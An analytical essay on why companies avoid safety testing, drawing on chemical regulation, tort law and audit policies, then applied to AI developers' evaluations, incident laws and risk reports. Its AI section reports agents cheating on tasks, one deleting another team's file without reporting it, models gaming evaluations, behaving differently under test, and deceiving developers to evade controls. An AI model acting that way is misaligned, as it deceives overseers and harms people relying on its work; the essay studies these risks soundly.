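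The last row matters most for a company that fears a bad result. Even if the study shows that the young are five times as sensitive, the limit is twice what it would have been without the study. As long as EPA drops the extra factor once it has the data, the company is worse off only if the young are more than ten times as sensitive. The rule gives companies a much better incentive to test than TSCA did. But EPA may keep some of the extra factor after finding that the young are more sensitive, which weakens the incentive.

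EPA also decides which data are reliable, and it has often reduced the factor to three or removed it. It kept the full factor for chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's developing brains. In 2020 it applied that factor and identified 11 crops on which farmers might safely keep using chlorpyrifos. The next year the Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to revoke the existing limits or change them to levels it could find safe. EPA revoked them all, but in 2023 the Eighth Circuit overturned that decision because the agency had not properly considered keeping the 11 uses.

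Regulators use similar uncertainty factors for other missing studies. When a company has only a 28-day animal study, ECHA's guidance calls for dividing the dose by a further six to allow for lifelong exposure, compared with two for a 90-day study. If both studies found the same no-effect dose, the limit in the example would be about 0.017 with the shorter study and 0.05 with the longer one, so a company would triple its limit by paying for the longer study. EPA can also add a factor of up to ten when an important study, such as one on reproduction, is missing.

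A regulator can apply these factors only if at least one study has provided a dose to divide. The factors encourage a company with some data to get more, but they do nothing about an untested chemical unless the law also keeps it off the market.

### Presuming that an untested product caused the harm

Lawsuits could impose a penalty where regulators have no data at all. Wagner proposed in 1997 that courts presume causation against a manufacturer that had not done basic tests. The plan has three parts:

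1. A victim has to show that the manufacturer did not do the minimum testing, that the victim was exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that the product might have caused the illness. The manufacturer then has to prove that it did not.
2. If the manufacturer did the minimum testing, the victim has to prove causation as before, even if the result was bad.
3. If it did a full set of tests that found little risk, and made the results public, nobody can sue it for the harm, even if later studies show that the product is dangerous.

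The minimum set of tests might be just the Ames test, at $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical. Testing all the untested chemicals in commerce would have cost a little over $100 million. The full set might follow the rules for pesticides or drugs and cost up to 100,000 times as much per chemical. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare. Wagner wanted Congress or a panel of experts to write clear lists of tests to avoid arguments about them in court.

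Margaret Berger, an expert on the law of evidence, went further in an article the same year. Courts ask both whether a substance can cause an illness (general causation) and whether it caused a particular person's illness (specific causation). Berger proposed that victims should not have to prove general causation when a company had negligently failed to test its product or to warn about it. The company could avoid liability only by proving that its product could not have caused the illness or that something else had. Berger did not list required tests and trusted juries to decide whether a company had done enough.

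A year later, the legal scholar Richard Pierce made the fullest attack on both plans in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*. He imagines a man with cancer who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. On an index that compares human exposure with the dose that gives rodents cancer, each scores 20 times as high as Alar, a controversial pesticide. The man could sue the producers of both drinks, and those companies could sue the producers of his bread, lettuce and beer. About half the substances scientists had tested by then caused cancer in animals, so almost any product would be a possible cause of his cancer.

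The most serious objection is that companies would pay for harm they did not cause. Doctors diagnosed about 1.3 million cases of cancer a year in the United States in the 1990s. At that rate, nearly 5,000 of a harmless product's million users would be diagnosed with cancer every year, and all of them might have a claim if its maker had not tested it. The payments would be a windfall for them and could drive useful products off the market. According to Pierce, Berger approved of holding Bendectin's manufacturer liable even though extensive studies had found no credible evidence that the drug caused birth defects.

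The orange juice example damages Berger's plan more than Wagner's. Under Wagner's plan, the juice company could end the presumption by running one cheap test on each substance, whatever the result. Pierce accepts that this test is probably worth its cost, but he thinks courts would find it illogical to punish a company with no data while protecting one that kept selling after a bad Ames test. The protection makes sense as an incentive, because companies will avoid the test if they would lose protection after a bad result. But a judge facing a sick person and a company that ignored a warning might well agree with Pierce.

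Pierce's highest cost estimate is less persuasive. He calculates that testing every untested chemical as thoroughly as a new drug would cost almost $9 trillion, about the size of the American economy at the time and more than 80,000 times the cost of Wagner's minimum. The estimate shows why courts should not make up the list of tests as they go along, but it does not show that a short list would be ruinously expensive.

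A company could complete the short list of tests, end the presumption, and still know very little about its product. The Ames test, for example, misses more than half of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, and it does not detect birth defects or nerve damage. A longer list would fix this but cost more, and would be easier to justify for chemicals made in large quantities.

American courts have not adopted either plan. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes and defends a broad consensus that victims must prove both general and specific causation. Some judges have been more flexible when a defendant exposed someone to an untested danger, but in a later essay Wagner warned that this flexibility still risked too many wrong verdicts and opportunistic lawsuits.

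That essay preferred the "knowledge remedy", proposed by the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav. A manufacturer would have to pay for research into whether its product is harmful, instead of paying damages straight away, and victims could use the results in later claims. Wagner (2023) develops this approach in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that companies sometimes find it cheaper to control the scientific record than to give up a harmful product. Tort law should therefore make them investigate what they have deliberately avoided finding out, as well as disclose what they know.

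A settlement with DuPont shows how well this can work. People living near a factory in West Virginia sued the company over C8, a PFAS chemical in their drinking water. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for independent scientists to study about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 the scientists found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that C8 can cause any disease with a probable link, and residents had agreed to drop claims for the others. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million.

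The knowledge remedy avoids most of the windfall problem, because nobody gets damages until there is evidence of harm. But it is slow, and it probably works only where people already have reason to suspect a product. The residents near the DuPont factory had been drinking the chemical for decades before the study began.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have taken a middle course with Directive 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. The directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, including AI systems, as well as physical goods such as chemicals. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

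A person who sues still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive helps in several ways. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer does not disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
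- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In very complex cases, it can presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely. The directive's preamble gives the examples of having to prove a link between a medicine and an illness and having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

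The first presumption is a traditional adverse inference. It applies to evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never tested its product has nothing to disclose and does not trigger it. The second could reach such a company, but only if another law required the test. The rule for complex cases may not help much either, because a person harmed by an untested chemical may have no studies to show that the chemical likely caused the harm.

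A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge obtainable when the product went on sale, but its own ignorance is not a defence. A company that skipped a feasible test could not use this defence if the test would have revealed the defect. Victims have up to 25 years to sue over illnesses that develop slowly, compared with ten years for most other injuries.

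Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, people there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which someone has to prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presume that providers who refused had been careless. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a provider's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore remain under national law, which differs between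 member states.

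## Reporting duties, audit privileges and amnesties

Lawmakers have also required companies to report dangers they already know about. Under section 8(e) of TSCA, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. The company is exempt if it knows that EPA already has the information. Congress included the provision in response to cases such as vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, EPA has received more than 20,000 of these reports since 1977.

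A company's duty to report can begin before a chemical is proven dangerous. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) states that a significant increase in tumours in an animal study, even benign ones, should be considered for immediate reporting. Some companies had been weighing such results against other evidence and wrongly dismissing them. The duty also covers chemicals still in research, even if the company believes nobody is exposed to them.

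But section 8(e) requires companies to report only what they know, so a company that never runs the animal study has nothing to report. Sending EPA a report costs little, and the duty probably deters testing mainly because regulators and courts may act on a bad result.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make some Teflon products, and the chemical contaminated drinking water near the company's factory in West Virginia. In 2004 EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA for more than two decades. According to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, EPA alleged in its complaint that DuPont knew of PFOA contamination at the factory as early as 1981 and failed to disclose studies of possible birth defects. EPA acted after the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group, petitioned it. In a statement published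 by CSRwire as *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), the group said that the company's own studies had shown the chemical reaching drinking water and newborn babies.

DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest civil administrative penalty in EPA's history, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) listed eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). They involved information on human health, contamination and animal toxicity that DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. DuPont did not admit liability, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

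EPA accused DuPont of concealing results from its studies of the chemical. If DuPont had never studied it, the company would have had no duty to report under section 8(e) and would have paid no penalty. The penalty was also small for 23 years of not reporting, averaging about $450,000 a year from 1981 to 2004. DuPont and Chemours later paid about 65 times as much to settle the residents' claims.

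As part of the settlement, DuPont agreed to spend $5 million on testing whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. An independent laboratory had trouble characterising the chemicals, and in 2013 EPA had DuPont spend the remaining $1.5 million on instruments for two universities, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

### The 1991 amnesty

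DuPont was not the only company with unreported studies. By 1990 some companies were telling EPA that its penalties discouraged them from searching their own files, since every old study they found might be another violation. In February 1991 EPA responded with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that signed up agreed to the following terms:

- It would search its files and submit every reportable study within 180 days. EPA later allowed extensions for companies with large volumes of records.
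- It would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million.
- EPA would seek no further penalties for reporting those studies late.
- EPA could still seek its normal penalties for any study the company wrongly left out.

The programme brought in thousands of overdue studies. Its $1 million cap made it especially attractive to companies with large backlogs. At $6,000 per study, a company reached the cap with its 167th study and could submit the rest for free. A company with 1,000 studies paid an average of $1,000 each.

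Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyze offers of a lower fine to people who confess to breaking a rule. Suppose an offender has a 30 percent chance of being caught and fined $333,000, which makes the expected fine about $100,000. If the government charges those who confess just under $100,000, they will confess, and breaking the rule remains about as costly as before. The government saves the expense of finding them, and they avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

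The amnesty is strong evidence that companies had kept many unfavourable results to themselves. The Challenge also brought in thousands of unpublished studies, but many of those may have been reassuring. Under the amnesty, companies submitted studies that they now accepted they should have reported as signs of substantial risk. Wagner therefore seems too generous to the industry in considering widespread secret testing unlikely, at least for the period before 1991.

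Still, submitting a study late does not prove that a company deliberately concealed it. Some companies had misjudged which results they had to report, and others may have forgotten what was in their files. The terms also encouraged companies to submit studies they were unsure they had to report, because leaving one out could cost far more than including it. An amnesty for old studies also could not provide data from tests that nobody had run.

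### Privilege, reduced penalties and immunity

The same problem arises when a company checks whether its factories obey pollution laws. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. When Coors told the state, officials sought more than $1 million in fines for violations they would never have learned of without the review. Businesses across the country used the case to argue for legal protection.

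Lawmakers and regulators have offered three kinds of protection for such reviews, known as environmental audits:

| Protection | What the company gains | What it usually has to do | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Nobody can use the audit report as evidence against it | Correct the violations it finds | Only what other laws require it to report |
| Reduced penalties | A smaller fine | Report and correct the violation promptly | The violation |
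| Immunity | No fine | Report and correct the violation | The violation |

These state laws generally grant immunity from government penalties. Immunity from lawsuits by injured people would go much further, because it would also deny them compensation.

EPA chose to reduce penalties. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, it waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the company found the violation through systematic audits, and reduces that part by 75 percent if the company found it some other way. In both cases, the company has to report the violation within 21 days (originally 10), correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a repeat. EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, so it would have been of little use to DuPont.

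Many states went further. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993, and by 2003, 26 states had privilege, immunity or both. ALEC, a group that drafts laws for state legislators, wrote a model bill, the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, that denies the privilege to companies that wilfully disregard environmental law or repeatedly violate it. The bill also lets state officials ask a judge to review an audit report in private and decide whether the company must disclose it.

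EPA opposed these laws. The agency argued that privileges "shield evidence of wrongdoing" and interfere with the public's right to know about hazards, according to a court ruling quoted in Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*. It also threatened to take back states' authority to run federal environmental programmes. Texas and Michigan amended their laws in 1997 to meet federal requirements on enforcement and public access.

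### Why ordinary fines discourage audits

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders already know what they have done. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that have to investigate to find out. An investigation creates documents and informs employees, so the regulator becomes more likely to discover any violation the company leaves uncorrected.

Suppose a factory has a leak that does harm valued at 100 and would cost 60 to fix. EPA has a 30 percent chance of discovering the leak if the company has investigated and a 15 percent chance if it has not. EPA sets the fine at 333, so a company that knows about the leak expects to pay 100 if it does nothing, which is enough to make it fix the leak. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 50. It would lose 10 by finding and fixing the leak, even if the investigation were free, while society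 would gain 40.

Some problems are not worth fixing. If the repair cost 120, the company would find the leak but not fix it, and the investigation would only have raised its expected fine from 50 to 100. Companies' usual complaint is about this increase. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that companies also gain too little from finding the problems that are worth fixing.

Their solution is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In the example, EPA would charge them 667 and the others 333, so both would expect to pay 100. Regulators usually can't tell who investigated, however, so the article suggests three indirect signs:

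1. **How the regulator found the violation.** Suppose EPA finds an incriminating document in 70 percent of its cases against companies that investigated, but in only 20 percent of its cases against the others. It could charge 133 when it has such a document and 800 when it does not. Both kinds of company would again expect to pay 100. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the sums work only if it is one and a third times the harm.)
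2. **Whether the company reported it.** EPA could charge 100 for a leak that the company reports and 667 for one that EPA discovers. A company that investigated and kept quiet would expect to pay 200, so it would do better to fix the leak or report it.
3. **Whether the company would have fixed it.** EPA could add a penalty for problems so cheap to fix that the company would have fixed them if it had known.

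The first method reduces the fine when a company's own audit report reveals its violation. It makes better use of audit documents than a privilege does, because regulators and victims can still read the report. The second method is closer to EPA's policy, and Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies may report minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones.

Leniency can also weaken the incentive to obey the law in the first place. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, shows that some companies may stop complying if an audit and a reduced fine cost less than compliance. If compliance costs 50 and the expected fine is 60, a company complies. If it could pay 40 for an audit and a reduced fine, it would break the rule, report itself and correct the problem.

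### What the audit laws changed

The most direct evidence on whether the laws led to more audits comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which surveyed 988 manufacturing facilities in more than 30 states. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results:

| | States with a privilege and immunity law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
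|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facilities that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The survey found no statistically significant effect of the laws on auditing or disclosure. Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which opposed the laws and paid for the survey, but EPA did not design the questions or write the report. A bigger weakness is that the survey counted audits without measuring how thorough they were. Only 41 percent of the facilities approached took part, and facilities that did no audits may have been less willing to answer.

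About 90 percent of the facilities said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors found them was a very important reason for auditing. In 1996, EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they reported and announcing that it would inspect mills the next year. Twelve disclosed violations. In Missouri, 45 rock-crushing companies came forward during a three-month offer and paid an average of about $20,000. EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000. Neither campaign had a comparison group, but both suggest that leniency works better when companies expect an inspection.

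The violations that companies report tend to be minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared cases under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999 with EPA's ordinary cases. About 91.5 percent of the self-reported violations involved missing reports or records, compared with 17 percent of the others. The average fine before any reduction was $5,674, against $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases. In one group of 600 violations that EPA had publicised, 511 came from a telephone company that had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such failures can matter to firefighters, but they are much less serious than failing to disclose a cancer study.

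The design of the policy may explain much of this difference. EPA can still recover the money a company saved by a violation, so companies gain most from reporting violations that saved them little. If a company has a 30 percent chance of getting caught, reporting pays only when EPA waives more than 70 percent of the fine. The fine for a missing form will often meet that condition, but the fine for years of operating without expensive pollution controls probably will not.

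Other studies measured pollution directly. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tracked toxic releases in 93 industries across all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. After controlling for national trends and for lasting differences between states and industries, they estimated that audit privilege reduced releases by about 8 to 16 percent and that full immunity raised them by about 5 to 12 percent. Their 2013 paper, *Self-Policing Statutes*, also found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

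These results are more favourable to privilege than the survey was. Both could be right if the laws made existing audits more thorough without increasing their number. But the separate estimates for privilege and immunity are less certain than they appear, because 20 of the 22 states with full immunity also had a privilege law, and only four had privilege alone. For a state with both, the estimated effects nearly cancel out, leaving a reduction of about 4 percent. Pollution may also have been changing for other reasons when states passed these laws.

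Stafford found evidence that EPA's policy and similar state policies improved compliance among hazardous waste facilities. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied companies that took part in EPA's programme. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases on average, and regulators inspected them less closely. Companies that volunteer may already be improving, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

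### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has a more successful system of protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details, then shares what it learns through public reports and safety alerts. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes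 or accidents, and the FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere.

NASA has received more than a million reports. Pilots have good reason to trust the system because the people who collect reports don't impose penalties. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers and usually know when something has gone wrong. A chemical company has to pay for a study to learn whether its product causes cancer, and its managers may never be exposed to the product. Confidential reporting would therefore be more useful for near misses inside a chemical plant than for missing toxicity tests.

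### Who learns about the danger

The 1991 amnesty reduced the penalty for failing to report studies. EPA could use all the studies it received, and the public could read them with confidential business information removed. The agreement settled only the government's claims, so people could still sue over injuries. An amnesty like this works best if companies believe it is the last one and expect strict enforcement afterwards. Otherwise, they may withhold their studies and wait for the next offer.

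An audit privilege can leave victims worse off. Suppose a company discovers during an audit that solvent has been leaking into a neighbour's well. If no other law requires a report, the company can repair the leak and keep the audit secret. The neighbour benefits from the repair but may never learn about the earlier exposure, and could not use the audit in court. The privilege harms victims less when the company must report the same facts anyway, as it often must for emissions.

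Extending privilege to toxicity tests would be riskier, because a company's own study may be the only evidence that its chemical causes a disease. Privilege also might not lead to more testing, because companies would still have to pay for the tests even if they could keep bad results secret.

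## Whether AI developers have the same reason not to test

A company can sell a solvent for decades without knowing whether it causes cancer, because the solvent dissolves grease equally well if it does. AI developers can't ignore their product's properties to the same extent, since customers choose a model largely for what it can do. Wagner's argument that companies benefit from ignorance therefore doesn't apply to much of what an AI developer might learn, but it holds fairly well for risks that customers never see.

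### What a developer gains from testing

Chemical companies were reluctant to pay for tests partly because rivals that made the same chemical would get the results for free. AI developers rarely have this problem, because each sells a different model. A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reveals little about Google's Gemini 4, so OpenAI keeps most of the benefit of a good result.

Useful abilities also overlap with dangerous ones. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, so a developer that wants the bank's business has to learn roughly how well its model could attack. Developers publish many of these results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI, and the company's own use of the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes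 risk reports. The one for August 2026 has 186 pages, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By contrast, most of the new-chemical notices EPA received contained no test data.

### What a bad result can cost

AI developers' internal records can end up in court, as chemical companies' records did. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, and that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denied responsibility.

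The flags fit Wagner's argument, because this evidence exists only because OpenAI monitored conversations. But the allegation about hurried testing gives developers a reason to test more. Ignorance also protects an AI developer less than it protected chemical companies, because the conversations survive, whereas someone who blames a cancer on a solvent often cannot show how much of it they breathed 20 years earlier.

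Two state laws require developers to report serious incidents. Both create knowledge-triggered duties, which begin only when the developer has certain information.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
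| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

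A bad test result does not by itself require an incident report under SB 53, but an increase in tumours in an animal study can require a report under TSCA. The California law should therefore discourage testing less than TSCA does. It gives developers more reason to avoid monitoring their own use of a model, because if they do not look for deception, they will not find any to report.

SB 53 partly makes up for this with duties that apply even if a developer has discovered nothing. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. But the law lets each company choose its tests, and it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with efficient methods could build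 a very capable model below that threshold.

Companies' own frameworks can also make a bad result expensive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Anthropic added strong safeguards after seeing worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biological tasks, and Amodei described these safeguards as very costly commercially. He also listed the delay of a model called Mythos among the sacrifices the company had made for safety.

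Anthropic ran the trials and acted on the results, which is evidence against the ignorance argument. It could also keep selling the model once it had added the safeguards, whereas a chemical company usually cannot remove the cancer risk from a solvent. A company has less reason to avoid finding a problem if it can fix the problem and keep selling the product.

But a company can also limit the consequences of a bad result by promising less. Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that its separate "frontier compliance framework", written to comply with SB 53, has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A developer with weaker commitments has less to fear from a test, but it is also less likely to change its behaviour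 because of the result.

Thresholds give companies a reason to prefer the milder reading of an uncertain result. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although their catastrophic risk was low.

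Anthropic may have described the result honestly, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. It also let METR read the private version. But people who saw only the public report would have had little idea how close the figure was to two.

### What outsiders can find out

Chemical manufacturers could often rely on nobody else testing their chemicals, because animal cancer studies take years. But outsiders can test a released AI model in days or weeks, without the developer's help.

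The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results from 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

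In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan had results for Astra and Neon about two weeks after their release, so a developer that skipped the test would not have kept its model's cheating rate from customers for long. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes its results harder for others to check.

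Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is also easier to notice when one has not tested its models. EPA had to deal with tens of thousands of existing chemicals and hundreds of manufacturers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside four frontier companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Outsiders still depend on developers for some kinds of access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether two OpenAI models could break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both succeeded with their cyber safeguards switched off (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). An ordinary customer could not have run the same test, because the public versions have safeguards.

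Even a developer that tests its models may publish the results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. These cases are weak evidence of strategic ignorance, because the companies may have tested before release and written up the results afterwards. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

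In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low. They agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

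METR had made a similar criticism earlier in the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic appears to have been willing to investigate. It had the right to veto the October review but let METR publish it without redactions. In August it also disclosed embarrassing facts, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviews suggest that a developer can test extensively and still have weak evidence about a serious risk.

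The public also sees less than the reviewers do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but chemical companies also used confidentiality to withhold safety data, and readers cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

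### How a developer can test and still not know

When a chemical company runs the Ames test, other laboratories know what the result means. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. NIST, the American standards agency, has called for standard ways to find and prevent cheating on tests of AI agents, but such methods are not yet in general use.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model can appear to solve a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that people and AI systems can both be unreliable at checking for cheating. It builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

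The opposite error, under-elicitation, is more dangerous. It happens when a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into servers by giving it one attempt at each of 50 tasks, and it fails them all. The same model might succeed at 20 of them for an attacker who gave it network-scanning software, a better prompt and ten attempts at each task.

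In a 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues examined techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

Toxicologists can partly solve this problem by raising the dose until the animals show an effect or the dose reaches an agreed limit. There is no agreed limit for how hard to test an AI model. A company could therefore run a test too weak to find anything and still satisfy a bill that required evaluation before release, or qualify for a safe harbour. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had chosen a weak test deliberately or had run out of time.

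A useful clue is whether a company tests dangerous skills as thoroughly as the skills that help it sell the model. If it gives the model the best tools and many attempts when measuring programming skill, but a bare prompt and one attempt when measuring skill at cyberattacks, it probably does not want to find out how good the model can be at cyberattacks.

AI test results also go out of date quickly, because new models appear so often. Gray Swan lists five from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone. A sound 1980 study of a chemical's toxicity is still informative, because the chemical has not changed. Tests can also become too easy for better models. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become saturated, which means that its models score too near the maximum for the tests to measure how much further their abilities go.

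### Which knowledge is likely to go missing

Customers and rivals will make sure that somebody measures how well a released model writes code, how often it cheats and how easily people can get around its safeguards. Developers have the least outside pressure to study what happens when they use models themselves, because customers do not see this use and outsiders can examine it only with the company's permission. Yet this use may pose the main danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers a model the company was using only internally, considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of misaligned models unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. Developers do study these risks, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, but the companies largely decide how closely to look.

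Rare harms are difficult to find, even for a developer that wants to find them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how tests can reassure a developer that initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance its programming assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks, passing 1,000 tests reduces that chance to below 1 in 20,000. But if it would write insecure code in only 1 in 10,000 tasks, passing 1,000 tests reduces the chance only to about 48 percent. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

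A developer would need about three million test runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million uses. That is far more practical with software than with animals, but someone still has to recognise the failure among three million records. Developers can also look for rare failures after release by monitoring how people use the model. But monitoring creates the kind of record that the Raine family cited in court, which gives developers the same reason not to look that chemical companies had.

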